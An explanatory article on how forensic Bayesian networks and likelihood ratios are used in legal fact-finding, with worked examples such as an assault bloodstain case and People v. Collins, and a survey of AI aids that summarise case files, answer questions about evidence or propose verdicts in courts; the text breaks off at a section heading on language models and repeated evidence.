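# What forensic Bayesian networks teach about AI assistance in legal fact-finding

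## Legal fact-finding, Bayes's rule and Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked statements, with a table of probabilities for each statement. A program uses it to calculate how evidence about some statements changes the probability of the others. Since the 1990s forensic scientists have used such networks to work out how strongly a bloodstain or a tuft of fibres supports one account of a crime over another. Some lawyers and statisticians wanted whole-case networks, which combine all the main evidence in a case and end in a probability of guilt or liability. Courts have mostly refused these, but have accepted calculations about single traces. The dispute matters again because judges now use language models (AI systems that produce text in response to text) to summarise files and draft rulings. Any AI system that helps someone organise, summarise or weigh evidence (an "AI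 aid") raises problems that the builders of forensic networks met decades earlier.

### Who decides, and how sure they must be

The fact-finder is whoever decides what happened in a case. In serious criminal trials in England and the United States, that is usually a jury of lay people, while the judge rules on the law and on which evidence the jurors may hear. In a trial without a jury, the judge also decides the facts. Dutch courts have no juries, and their judges give written reasons that others can check afterwards, whereas an English or American jury normally announces only a verdict. Hampson and van Leeuwen, in *Investigating the value of qualitative Bayesian networks of complete cases*, each built a network of a 2025 Dutch appeal verdict on the armed robbery of a supermarket. This was possible because the court had set out what it relied on: camera footage, eyewitnesses, the way the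 robber walked, a weapon and phone location data. No single item was strong, and the conviction rested on all of them together.

In a criminal case the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. English judges now usually tell jurors that they must be sure of guilt before they convict. In most civil cases the claimant need only show that a claim is more likely true than not. English lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities, and American lawyers call it the preponderance of the evidence.

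*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (Mortera and Thompson, 2025) illustrates the fact-finder's task with a hypothetical case that closely follows a real Californian one in which Thompson advised the defence. At night, a police officer sees a man running from a park where someone has just stabbed a drug dealer to death. The man has the dealer's blood on his clothes. The prosecution says he stabbed the dealer in a quarrel over a drug deal. The defence says he came to buy drugs and saw a third person stab the dealer, who stumbled against him before falling. The defence does not have to offer its own story and may simply attack the prosecution's, but defendants often offer one.

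Most witnesses may report only what they saw or heard. An expert may also give an opinion on a subject that calls for special knowledge, and the fact-finder may reject it. In the park case, a DNA analyst could say how strongly the test results support the view that the blood was the dealer's. But both sides' stories already include that, and they disagree about how the blood got there and who held the knife. Forensic scientists distinguish questions of source (whose blood is it?), activity (what did people do?) and offence (is he guilty of murder?), and a DNA match is direct evidence only about the source. Under the usual forensic guidance in Europe, an expert therefore compares how probable the findings are on each side's account. The fact-finder judges how probable each account is, because that depends on everything else in the trial.

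### Bayes's rule

Probability here means a degree of belief based on evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), most defenders of probability in law interpret it this way. The man either stabbed the dealer or he did not, and the night cannot be repeated to count how often he did. Critics worry that such beliefs are arbitrary. Defenders usually reply that the beliefs should follow measured frequencies where those exist and common experience where they don't, with a range of values instead of a single figure if necessary.

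Bayes's rule fixes how a degree of belief should change when evidence comes in. It is simplest in odds: a probability of 80% is the same thing as odds of 4 to 1. For two rival hypotheses (statements about what happened), $H_1$ and $H_2$, and a piece of evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

By Bayes's rule, posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds. The prior probability of a hypothesis is its probability before considering the evidence, and the posterior probability is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. If the ratio is 1, the evidence does not change the odds, however unusual it is. Suppose that 3% of abused children and 3% of other children rock back and forth. Rocking is then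 rare, but it is not evidence of abuse because its likelihood ratio is 1.

Mortera and Thompson chose the probabilities below for the park case by their own judgement, and they invite readers to try others. The last column gives the ratio of the two probabilities.

| Evidence | Probability if he was the killer | Probability if he was a witness | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was running near the scene | 0.99 | 0.8 | 1.24 |
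| He had the victim's blood on his clothes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.13 |
| A local resident saw nobody else nearby | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| He refused to answer police questions | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |

The blood barely changes the odds, though it sounds like the most damning item, because a bystander whom the dying man fell against would probably be bloody too. Mortera and Thompson start from even odds and multiply by the likelihood ratios for the evidence: 1 × 1.24 × 1.13 × 9 × 3 ≈ 38. Odds of 38 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 97% that the suspect was the killer. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, the same evidence gives a probability of about 28%.

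A probability of 97% would easily meet the civil standard, which on a probabilistic reading requires more than 50%, but whether it would be enough to convict is less clear, because courts generally decline to put a figure on reasonable doubt. In the late 1960s John Kaplan and Alan Cullison applied decision theory to the question, which makes the threshold depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and $p$ is the probability of guilt, then convicting has an expected loss of $10(1-p)$ and acquitting has an expected loss of $p$. Convicting therefore has the lower expected loss when $p$ is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Philosophers and lawyers have disagreed ever since about whether a verdict should depend on passing any such threshold.

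### What a network adds

Multiplying the four ratios is valid only if the four items are independent given which story is true, as Mortera and Thompson assume. For instance, if the defendant was the killer, learning that he ran must not change the probability that he stayed silent. Evidence often does not meet this condition. Two more items then turn up in the park case. The defendant says that the killer was "a huge Samoan guy", in a city where Pacific Islanders are about 1% of the population. A defence consultant also reports that one bloodstain at the scene has a DNA profile that belongs to neither the victim nor the defendant and is very rare in most populations but much more common among Samoans.

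The weight of the defendant's statement blaming a Samoan depends on whether he had heard about the consultant's finding before he made it. Mortera and Thompson put the probability that he would blame a Samoan if he were the killer at 1 if he knew of the finding, since it gives him a convenient story, and at 0.05 if he did not. If the killer really was a Samoan, they put it at 1 either way. So, given the consultant's finding, the statement favours a Samoan killer over the defendant by 20 to 1 if he did not know of the finding, and favours neither if he did. The two pieces of evidence are dependent, meaning that learning one changes the probability of the other even with the hypothesis held fixed. The statement therefore has no single likelihood ratio that can be multiplied in without regard to the other evidence.

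A network handles this with arrows and tables. Each statement is a point on the diagram (a node), and an arrow runs from one statement to another that directly depends on it. In the park case, an arrow runs from "killer or witness" to each of the four items in the table above, and no arrows join those items to each other. Three arrows run into the defendant's remark, from who the killer was, from whether the DNA report supports the Samoan story, and from whether the defendant knew of the report. Every statement has a probability table with an entry for each combination of values of the statements that feed into it, which makes twelve combinations for the defendant's remark. A statement with no incoming arrows, such as the hypothesis itself, has a table of just its prior probabilities. Arrows may not form a loop.

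The user then marks which statements the evidence has settled, and software recalculates the rest. The calculation also works against the direction of the arrows, which is essential because the arrows mostly lead from what happened to the traces it left, and the fact-finder has only the traces. People are bad at doing this in their heads, even for tiny networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three statements. The prior probability that the suspect is the murderer is 1%. His blood type matches a stain at the scene, as it would for 6.3% of innocent people. A witness saw him near the scene, which has a probability of 70% if he is guilty and 40% if he is not. Given both pieces of evidence, the probability of guilt is 22%, which is lower than most readers guess.

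The probability tables in a Bayesian network can be wrong. As Mortera and Thompson put it, the software shows how a rational observer who agrees with the model should update her beliefs, and someone who rejects an arrow or a number has no reason to accept the result. But because the network states these assumptions explicitly, an opponent can change one and run the program again to see how the result changes.

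### From palm prints to whole cases

The modern debate began in 1970, when the lawyer Michael Finkelstein and the statistician William Fairley proposed that an expert could use Bayes's rule in front of a jury. In their example, a palm print on a knife, the expert would show jurors how a match of known rarity should change a range of prior probabilities, and each juror would choose the prior that fitted the other evidence. The next year Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer, attacked the idea as "trial by mathematics", and the phrase stuck. Richard Lempert proposed in 1977 that likelihood ratios could serve as a measure of relevance, and DNA profiling later gave courts a kind of evidence that came with numbers. Interest in networks for legal fact-finding began to grow in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In 1997 the statistician Philip Dawid and the forensic scientist Ian Evett used a network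 to analyse a burglary in which a tuft of fibres and the blood of a security guard both pointed to one suspect. The fibres bore on whether he had climbed through the cut grille and the blood on whether he had punched the guard, so it was unsafe simply to multiply their likelihood ratios.

Franco Taroni and colleagues published a textbook on this approach for forensic scientists in 2006, and a much enlarged edition in 2014. Their networks mostly concern traces. *A General Structure for Legal Arguments About Evidence Using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and Lagnado, 2012) addresses legal argument as a whole, and proposes small standard patterns that could be combined into a network for an entire case. Hampson and van Leeuwen count three Dutch criminal trials in which one side presented a Bayesian model of the complete case. The prosecution did so in two and the defence in one, and all three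 courts declined to use the model.

### Four kinds of AI aid

AI has come into courts faster than Bayesian networks did, and in a different way. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, lists 176 digital tools for justice systems, mainly European ones. Of the 51 tools added for 2025, 33 support decisions in some way and two predict the outcome of litigation. It includes no reported cases of decisions made without human supervision. "Decision support" covers very different kinds of help, and four kinds are worth distinguishing when weighing evidence.

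An AI aid can summarise the case file. The Los Angeles County Superior Court has been testing a tool from the start-up Learned Hand, which runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, since February 2026. Six judges and their research attorneys use it to summarise motions, do legal research and help draft tentative rulings, mostly in civil cases, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). The court says that it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, although the contract also allows live cases. Every output links to the source material in the file, according to the Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool* (2026). These links help a reader check what a summary contains, but they are much less useful for finding what it leaves out.

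It can also answer questions about the evidence, in which case the judge chooses what to ask. The National Center for State Courts' *AI sandbox* lets American courts upload documents and put questions to several language models. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) notes that judges in England and Wales have Microsoft's general-purpose assistant Copilot on their own platform, under a policy that AI should support their decisions and not replace them. In *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios*, Keppens uses a network to calculate the likelihood ratio and the language model GPT-5.4 to explain in ordinary English where the figure came from.

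A more ambitious aid proposes a verdict, or a probability of one. The clearest example is in private arbitration, where the American Arbitration Association has since November 2025 offered an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that turn on documents alone, if both parties agree to it. As the association's *AI Arbitrator* page explains, the system summarises each side's claims and exhibits, and the parties correct the summaries. It then analyses the key issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The parties never see the analysis or the draft award, so they can correct the system's account of the evidence but not its weighing of it. In Kazakhstan's courts, a digital assistant for judges predicts possible outcomes from similar past decisions, according to Silk Way TV's *Judge's digital assistant rollout nears completion in Kazakhstan*. The Oxford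 Institute of Technology and Justice's *Kazakhstan's AI Integration in Criminal Justice* (2026) finds no public record of courts there using AI in criminal cases as they do in civil and administrative ones. Such a forecast estimates what judges tend to decide, which is not a quantity in Bayes's rule and may be a poor guide to whether a particular defendant did what is alleged.

All these tools are for judges, court staff or arbitrators, not jurors. The UK government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* describes assistants for legal professionals and staff, even though it is a plan for the Crown Court, where English juries sit.

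Finally, an AI aid can draft the network itself. This could save time, since one of the two modellers of the supermarket robbery spent 3.1 hours on the verdict and the other 9.5. Such aids are still at the research stage. *CHARLIE* (2026) presents a system that reads forensic documents and extracts candidate variables for a network's statements, but leaves the probabilistic modelling for later. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025), other researchers asked language models to fill in the probability tables of eighty published networks.

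## How a network for a case is built and calculated

The arithmetic in a Bayesian network is the same whether a forensic scientist or a language model fills in the tables. In *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings*, Biedermann, Vuille and Taroni (2012) trace the method to AI researchers of the early 1980s who wanted to apply probability theory to problems of realistic size. Software does the calculation in real cases, but a case with four statements is small enough to calculate by hand.

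### A bloodstain and an innocent visit

Suppose someone attacks a man in his home, and the police find a bloodstain in the hall that did not come from the victim. The defendant says he made a friendly visit to the victim the day before and had a cut on his hand at the time. The invented figures below make up a complete network for the case.

| Statement | Arrows into it | Probability that it is true |
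|---|---|---|
| G: the defendant did it | none | 0.01 |
| V: he visited innocently the day before | none | 0.2 |
| S: the bloodstain is his | from G and V | 0.9 if G; 0.05 if V but not G; 0 if neither |
| R: the laboratory reports a match | from S | 1 if S; 0.001 if not S |

The 0.001 is the false-match rate, which covers both laboratory mistakes and matches to a stranger who happens to share the defendant's DNA profile.

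The likelihood ratio of the match for G needs two probabilities. If the defendant did it, the stain is his with probability 0.9, and the laboratory then certainly reports a match. Otherwise a false match is still possible:

$$P(R\mid G)=0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0.001=0.9001$$

If he did not do it, his blood can be there only because of the visit, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01:

$$P(R\mid \text{not }G)=0.01\times 1+0.99\times 0.001=0.01099$$

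Dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio of about 82. The prior odds were 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are about 82 to 99, or a probability of about 45%.

It may be easier to follow as a count. Imagine 100,000 cases like this one, in proportions that follow the table.

| | Cases | Cases with a reported match |
|---|---|---|
| He did it, and had visited | 200 | 180 |
| He did it, and had not visited | 800 | 720 |
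| He did not do it, and had visited | 19,800 | 1,009 |
| He did not do it, and had not visited | 79,200 | 79 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,988 |

The defendant did it in 900 of the 1,988 cases with a match, or 45%. In the other 1,088 he was innocent, and in almost all of those he had visited and bled.

### What a missing arrow means

The laboratory's result depends directly on whose blood it tested, not on how the blood got there, so no arrow runs from G to R. R is therefore conditionally independent of G and V given S, which means that once S is known, learning G or V doesn't change the probability of R.

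This greatly reduces the number of probabilities someone has to supply. Four true-or-false statements can combine in 16 ways, so without any such assumptions someone would have to supply 15 probabilities (the sixteenth follows, since they add up to 1). The network needs only eight: one each for G and V, four for S and two for R. With twenty statements, the full list would have more than a million probabilities, but a network in which no statement has more than two arrows coming in needs at most 80.

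But each missing arrow is an assumption that may be false. If the analyst knows that detectives already have a confession, she may be readier to see a match in a faint profile, and then R depends on more than whose blood it is. Similarly, witnesses who have talked to each other no longer give independent accounts. The network also has no arrow between G and V, so it assumes that a friendly visitor is exactly as likely as anyone else to be the attacker. A prosecutor might object that a visitor would have known the layout of the house. An AI aid that gives only an overall assessment of the evidence also depends on assumptions like these, but it gives the defence no diagram in which to find and dispute them.

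### How one explanation weakens another

If a neighbour now confirms the visit, only the two rows of the count in which the defendant had visited still apply. He did it in 180 of those 1,189 matches, so the probability that he did it drops from 45% to about 15%, although the laboratory's finding has not changed. If travel records instead show that he was abroad the day before, only the two rows in which he had not visited apply. He did it in 720 of those 799 matches, or about 90%.

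Statisticians call this "explaining away". Before the test, G and V were independent, so learning of a visit would not have changed the probability of guilt. The match raises the probability of both, G from 1% to 45% and V from 20% to about 60%, but after it, evidence for one lowers the probability of the other. Both can still be true, since the defendant could have visited on Monday and attacked on Tuesday.

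People find this kind of inference hard. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, note that people lower their estimate of one cause when they learn of another, but by less than the structure of the problem requires. Shengelia and Lagnado (2021), in *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians*, tested this with a story based on a real English case, in which a baby's injuries led to an accusation of abuse but turned out to come from a rare blood disorder. They told 127 American participants that 1 in 100 children admitted with bleeding like the baby's had been abused and 1 in 1,000 had the disorder. The participants then estimated both probabilities after each new piece of evidence.

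The participants' estimates mostly moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amounts. Before hearing any further evidence, they put the probability of abuse at 53% on average and of the disorder at 27%, far above the rates they had just read. Bruises, which both causes would produce, should have raised both probabilities, but the average for the disorder rose only from 27% to 28%. A positive blood test later raised it from 16% to 95%, more than the participants' own assumptions justified. Shengelia and Lagnado attribute this to "zero-sum" thinking, in which people treat the two causes as sharing a fixed total probability and so discount evidence that supports both. In a further experiment, reminding participants before every question that both causes, or neither, might be true did not eliminate it.

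Language models make a different pattern of errors. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than twenty models problems about two causes of one effect that 48 students had answered in an earlier study. They measured explaining away as the drop in one cause's probability when the other is present rather than absent. In the assault case, that drop is from 90% to 15%, or 75 points. The students' average drop was about 10 points, and most models showed a much larger one. Adding irrelevant sentences to the question shrank the drop in many models, and asking for step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.

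That looks encouraging for an AI aid, but the problems came without probabilities, so nobody can say what the right gap was, and none of them was about a legal case. The reason for the models' strictness is more troubling. They treated the causes named in the question as nearly the only possible ones, while the students allowed for causes that nobody had mentioned. Police files do not list every innocent way for blood to reach a wall, and a fact-finder who considers only the two explanations presented will overrate one when the other is ruled out.

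### Whose blood, what he did, and what crime

After the match, the probability that the stain is the defendant's is about 95%, and the probability that he did it is 45%. Both follow from the same evidence and tables, but they differ because S is a hypothesis about source and G is a hypothesis about activity. The Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science's *Hierarchy of propositions* adds a narrower level, sub-source, which concerns only whose DNA the laboratory detected, not whether it came from blood or something else.

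G can also be true without the defendant having committed an offence. *Activity level propositions*, from the Leverhulme centre, gives the example of a defendant who kicked someone. The kick may have been lawful, so the court must still decide whether it was assault. In the attack at the house, a successful plea of self-defence would leave G true and the defendant innocent. A fuller network would need a separate statement for the offence, with arrows from G and from any statements relevant to self-defence.

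The likelihood ratio of the match also changes with the level. For S it is 1,000, because the match is certain if the stain is his and has a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is not. For G it is 82. Someone who applies the 1,000 directly to guilt gets posterior odds of 1,000 to 99, or about 91%, which is double the correct figure. This calculation includes the prior probability and uses Bayes's rule, but it applies the ratio for S to G. The result is close to the 90% that follows from ruling out the visit, because both calculations leave a false match as the only innocent explanation, which amounts to assuming that the defendant is lying about the visit.

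Better laboratory work would not close the gap. Even if the court were certain that the stain was his, the likelihood ratio for G would be 0.9/0.01 = 90, and the posterior would be 48%. Making the false-match rate a million times smaller therefore adds less than three percentage points to the posterior. Evidence about the visit, or about how easily a cut hand leaves blood in a hall, would help more.

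Experts have mixed up levels in real trials. The main evidence against Barry George, convicted of murdering the television presenter Jill Dando, was a single particle of firearm residue in his coat pocket. An expert later put the probability of finding it at 1 in 100 whether or not George had fired the gun, so it was no evidence either way, and George won his appeal in 2007. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the expert's testimony switched between pairs of hypotheses. At one point the prosecution's hypothesis was that the particle came from the gun that killed Dando, which would make finding matching residue certain. A language model makes the same jump between levels when it turns "the stain matches the defendant" into "forensic evidence shows he was the attacker". A fluent summary has no table where the reader could notice that the step about the visit is missing.

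### Changing the inputs

Nobody measured the eight numbers in the assault case. Sensitivity analysis means recalculating with different inputs to see how much the answer changes. Each row below changes one number and keeps the rest the same.

| Input | Original value | Changed to | Probability of G after the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-match rate | 0.001 | 0.01 | 31% |
| | | 0.0001 | 47% |
| Probability of the visit | 0.2 | 0.05 | 72% |
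| | | 0.5 | 26% |
| Probability that he left blood on an innocent visit | 0.05 | 0.01 | 75% |
| | | 0.1 | 30% |
| Prior probability of G | 0.01 | 0.001 | 8% |
| | | 0.1 | 90% |

The prior matters most, and people disagree about where it should come from. Among the other inputs, the two numbers about the visit matter more than a tenfold improvement in the laboratory. This gives a lawyer who can afford one more expert some idea of what to ask about.

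Varying the inputs sometimes settles a matter. In *State v. Boyd*, a 1983 Minnesota paternity case, an expert testified that 1,121 unrelated men would have to be tested before another was found with the right genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a 1 in 1,121 chance that a random man would match, and finds that the probability of paternity exceeds 90% for any prior above about 0.8%. The mother's testimony alone would put the prior well above that, so the court did not need to agree on an exact figure. In the assault case, however, plausible changes to a single input move the answer between 8% and 90%, and anyone using the network honestly would report that range.

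Changing one input at a time can still mislead, because the effect of one input can depend on another. Raising the false-match rate to 0.01 lowers the probability of guilt from 45% to 31% while the visit is in doubt. If the visit is ruled out, the same change lowers it from 90% to 48%, because a false match is then the only innocent explanation left. Changing the numbers also won't reveal a missing arrow, so someone has to question the diagram itself.

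### Building blocks and the size of tables

Drawing the diagram from scratch for every case would be slow and error-prone, so modellers reuse small patterns called idioms, such as those Fenton and colleagues proposed for legal argument. The assault network contains two of these patterns. In the first, an arrow runs from a hypothesis to its evidence (S to R). In the second, called a common effect, arrows run from two possible causes to one result (G and V to S), which produces explaining away. Reversing the arrows of the second pattern gives the common-cause idiom, in which one cause has arrows to several pieces of evidence, as when a burglar leaves both fibres and blood.

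In the doctoral thesis *Follow the trace* (University of Amsterdam, 2025), Vink collected 19 idioms from the literature and sorted them into five groups by purpose. Some break a story into events, some combine several findings into one, and others add doubts about the quality of a measurement. An idiom mostly gives the structure of part of a network, without the numbers. Modellers combine several idioms into a template for a type of case, then fill in the probability tables for the case at hand. Mortera and Thompson describe a related device, in which a sub-network is treated as a single part of a larger one.

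Much of the work in building a network is keeping the tables small. Modellers call the statements with arrows into another its parents, and each extra true-or-false parent doubles the table, so two parents require four numbers, as for S, and $n$ parents require $2^n$. If a stain could have reached the hall by eight routes, a single table would need 256 entries, and hardly anyone could give a sensible probability for the stain if routes one, four and seven happened and the others did not. Vink's "synthesis" idioms add intermediate statements between the routes and the stain. If the modeller combines the routes in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until one remains, seven tables of four entries can replace the single table, provided that the routes work separately.

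The wording of a statement also matters. Vink considers a statement such as "blood of this type reached the victim", with an arrow leading to it from the suspect's alleged act. An expert then has to estimate how probable the transfer is if the suspect did not commit the act, which is impossible without knowing what happened instead. If the statement reads "blood reached the victim through this act", that probability is 0. Splitting S in this way gives one statement for blood left in the attack (0.9 if G) and one for blood left on the visit (0.05 if V). If he both visited and attacked, the probability that the stain is his is then 0.905, where the original table had 0.9. The difference is trivial, but the new figure follows from the others, so nobody had to guess it.

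When tables grow like this, there are soon too few real cases to fill them. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian decision approach to classify crime scene observations in sharp-force fatalities*, built a network to help pathologists decide whether a death by stabbing or cutting was suicide or homicide. They had 51 deaths from Bologna, 24 of them suicides, and used four findings: where the body lay, whether the weapon was near it, whether there were stab wounds in the back, and whether the dead person had a psychiatric diagnosis. These findings combine in 24 ways, which leaves about two deaths per combination. None of the suicides had stab wounds in the back, so simple counting would also give suicide a probability of zero whenever such wounds appear. They therefore fitted a statistical formula with a few adjustable weights and built the network from that. All 51 deaths had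 a clear cause, so the network has not been tested on the doubtful deaths for which a pathologist would want help.

There is no agreed idiom for two complete stories that cannot both be true. A common method adds the statement "exactly one of these is true" and marks it as known. Vink reports Ronald Meester and Klaas Slooten's objection that this changes the prior probabilities before any evidence has come in. In the assault example, if exactly one of G (0.01) and V (0.2) had to be true, the probability of G would rise from 1% to nearly 4% without any evidence. Vink prefers to build one network for each side's story and compare them, and *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging* (Neil, Fenton and colleagues, 2019) develops a method for doing so. Separate networks also let the two sides disagree about which arrows to draw.

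### The sounds on the emergency call

An English case shows how these parts work together. A baby suffered serious injuries while alone in a room with a parent, who called the emergency services. The recording of the call contained an odd noise. At trial, the prosecution said the noise was the defendant scraping the baby's blood off the wall, but offered no expert evidence for this. The jury convicted. While preparing an appeal, the defence had an audio expert listen again, and the expert found four similar sounds. A television was audible during one of them, and it stood downstairs, some way from the bloodstained wall. The defence now had an alternative explanation, that the defendant was rubbing his face, which a police statement recorded he often did.

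Smit, Lagnado and colleagues (2016), in *Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence*, modelled the audio evidence before and after these discoveries. The trial network had only two statements: that the defendant scraped the wall and that a scraping-like sound is on the recording. For the appeal, they changed the rival hypothesis from "he did not scrape the wall" to "he was rubbing his face" and added five statements: what he was doing during the second sound, whether that sound was scraping-like, whether the two sounds were similar, whether the television was audible, and whether the police saw him rubbing his face. They left out motive, intent and the question of guilt. Even certainty that he scraped the wall would not have settled how the baby was injured.

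Many of the numbers were illustrative. Smit and colleagues translated verbal expressions such as "very likely" into probabilities, and put the chance that scraping would produce a scraping-like sound at 0.95. They could not estimate how often rubbing one's face sounds like scraping, or how often two different activities produce similar sounds. To see how the evidence interacted, they set these at 0.5 and 0.1 and started from even odds.

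| Evidence counted so far | Probability that the disputed sound was scraping |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Both sounds are scraping-like | 68% |
| The two sounds are similar | 77% |
| The television was audible during the second sound | 45% |

The defence discovered that the sounds were similar, but on these figures the similarity initially helped the prosecution. Each sound taken alone is more probable if it was scraping. Similarity suggests that both had the same cause, so the two pieces of evidence for scraping reinforce each other. The television then makes it improbable that the second sound came from the wall upstairs, and because the sounds are linked, it also makes this less probable for the first. A summary of the file that listed the similarity as a point for the defence would have reported the defence's argument accurately, but it would have been wrong about the effect of the similarity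 until the television was taken into account.

The audio expert had not said how often different activities produce similar sounds, and which side the evidence favours depends on that figure. With the chance that rubbing sounds like scraping held at 0.5, the evidence as a whole favours the defence if the figure is below 35% and the prosecution if it is higher. Smit and colleagues concluded that the defence should be careful about presenting the new evidence until somebody had recorded people scraping walls and rubbing their faces and compared the sounds.

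They claimed that such a network identifies crucial gaps in the evidence, and the case supports this. They also made the larger claim that it would enable judges and juries to weigh each item and see how the items interact, but the study did not show the network to any judges or juries. The model leaves out every cause of the sound other than scraping and rubbing, because nobody could run an experiment on "any other activity". Smit and colleagues acknowledge that their likelihood ratio therefore compares only those two explanations, and could equal 1 even if the evidence made a third more probable. The paper does not name the case or report how the appeal ended, so there is no verdict to compare with the calculation.

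## Pieces of evidence that depend on each other

Smit and colleagues could not weigh the two sounds on the emergency call one at a time, because both probably had the same cause. Probability theory has a rule for this. For any hypothesis $H$ and any two pieces of evidence,

$$P(E_1,E_2\mid H)=P(E_1\mid H)\times P(E_2\mid E_1,H)$$

The last term is the probability of the second piece of evidence given both the hypothesis and the first piece. When the pieces are dependent, this differs from $P(E_2\mid H)$, so multiplying their separate likelihood ratios usually gives the wrong combined likelihood ratio.

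Two witnesses' accusations are dependent only if someone who already knows whether the accused is guilty would expect the second more after hearing the first. Agreement alone doesn't show this. Two honest witnesses who have never met will often agree because they saw the same man, so the first accusation will make the second seem more likely to anyone who doesn't know whether he is guilty.

### People v. Collins

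In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in an alley in San Pedro, Los Angeles, and took her purse. She saw a young woman with blond hair running away. John Bass, who was at the end of the alley, saw a woman with a blond ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and a moustache. Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, an interracial couple with a yellow Lincoln. The identification was weak, as the Supreme Court of California recounted in *People v. Collins* (1968). Brooks could not identify Janet and had never seen the driver, and Bass had been unsure of Malcolm at a police line-up.

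The prosecutor therefore called a mathematics instructor from a state college, who used dice to explain the "product rule". The chance of rolling a two is 1 in 6, so the chance of rolling it twice in a row is 1 in 36. The instructor could not say how common yellow cars were, so the prosecutor supplied all the frequencies himself.

| Characteristic | Prosecutor's frequency |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
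| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blond hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

Their product is 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor called his figures conservative and told the jury that the real chance of anyone else matching was "something like one in a billion". The jury convicted both defendants. Malcolm appealed, and the court overturned his conviction by six votes to one.

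The court found two faults in the calculation. First, the prosecution had offered no evidence for any of the six frequencies, and the court doubted that anyone could collect it, since nobody could say which cars and people might have been in the area. Second, nobody had shown that the characteristics were independent, although the instructor had acknowledged that the rule required independence. Perfect data on each characteristic separately would not have fixed this second fault. Most men with beards also have moustaches, for example. If nine in ten do, the two together have a frequency of 9 in 100, not the 1 in 40 that the prosecutor's method gives, and correcting that one pair changes 1 in 12 million to about 1 in 3.3 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that blond hair and ponytails may go together too.

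Bass's possible mistakes also depended on each other. Only he reported the beard, the moustache and the ponytail, and he saw the driver as the car went past. If he had a poor view, he could have been wrong about all three. The court also said that no formula could establish that the witnesses had observed correctly.

The court also objected to using the calculation at all, because even a correct figure would show only how rare such couples were. In an appendix, it assumed that the 1 in 12 million figure was right and that about 12 million couples could have been in the area. Given that at least one couple fitted the description, the chance that another did too was about 41%. The court nevertheless saw no inherent conflict between law and mathematics. Three decades later in England, a paediatrician made the same multiplication error at the trial of Sally Clark when he squared the chance of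 a single cot death.

### Two witnesses

Suppose a witness would accuse a guilty defendant with probability 0.9 and an innocent one with probability 0.1, and the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 99. One accusation has a likelihood ratio of 9. If a second, equally reliable witness independently accuses the defendant, the combined ratio is 9 × 9 = 81, the posterior odds are 81 to 99, and the probability of guilt is 45%. If the second witness merely repeats the first, the second accusation was certain to follow whether or not the defendant is guilty, so its ratio is 1, the combined ratio stays at 9, and the probability of guilt is 8%.

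Usually nobody knows which of these happened. Suppose there is an even chance that the second witness is repeating the first. If the defendant is guilty, the probability of the second accusation given the first is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If he is innocent, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The two accusations together have a likelihood ratio of 9 × 0.95/0.55, or about 15.5, which gives a probability of guilt of 14%.

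| Chance that the second witness repeats the first | Likelihood ratio for both | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 45% |
| 10% | 43 | 30% |
| 25% | 26 | 21% |
| 50% | 15.5 | 14% |
| 100% | 9 | 8% |

If there is an even chance that the second witness is copying the first, the answer is closer to 8% than to 45%. Two accusations are much more probable if the second witness is copying than if the witnesses are independent, so their agreement raises the probability of copying from 50% to 86%. Even a 10% initial probability of copying nearly halves the combined likelihood ratio.

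A network for independent witnesses has one arrow from "he is guilty" to each accusation. An extra arrow from the first accusation to the second records the possible repetition, and gives the second accusation this table:

| | First witness accused him | First witness did not |
|---|---|---|
| He is guilty | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| He is innocent | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The modeller can also add a separate statement, "the second witness is repeating the first", with its own arrow into the second accusation. Evidence about contact between the witnesses can then be linked to that statement. Phone records that rule out any contact would bring the answer back to 45%.

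Considering evidence jointly can also make it stronger. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) describes an eyewitness whose story would clear the defendant but is so unusual that it sounds invented. If another witness independently tells the same story, the two accounts may be stronger evidence together than separately, because two liars would rarely invent the same odd story. As with copying, the remedy is to use a single likelihood ratio for both testimonies.

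### How language models treat repeated evidence

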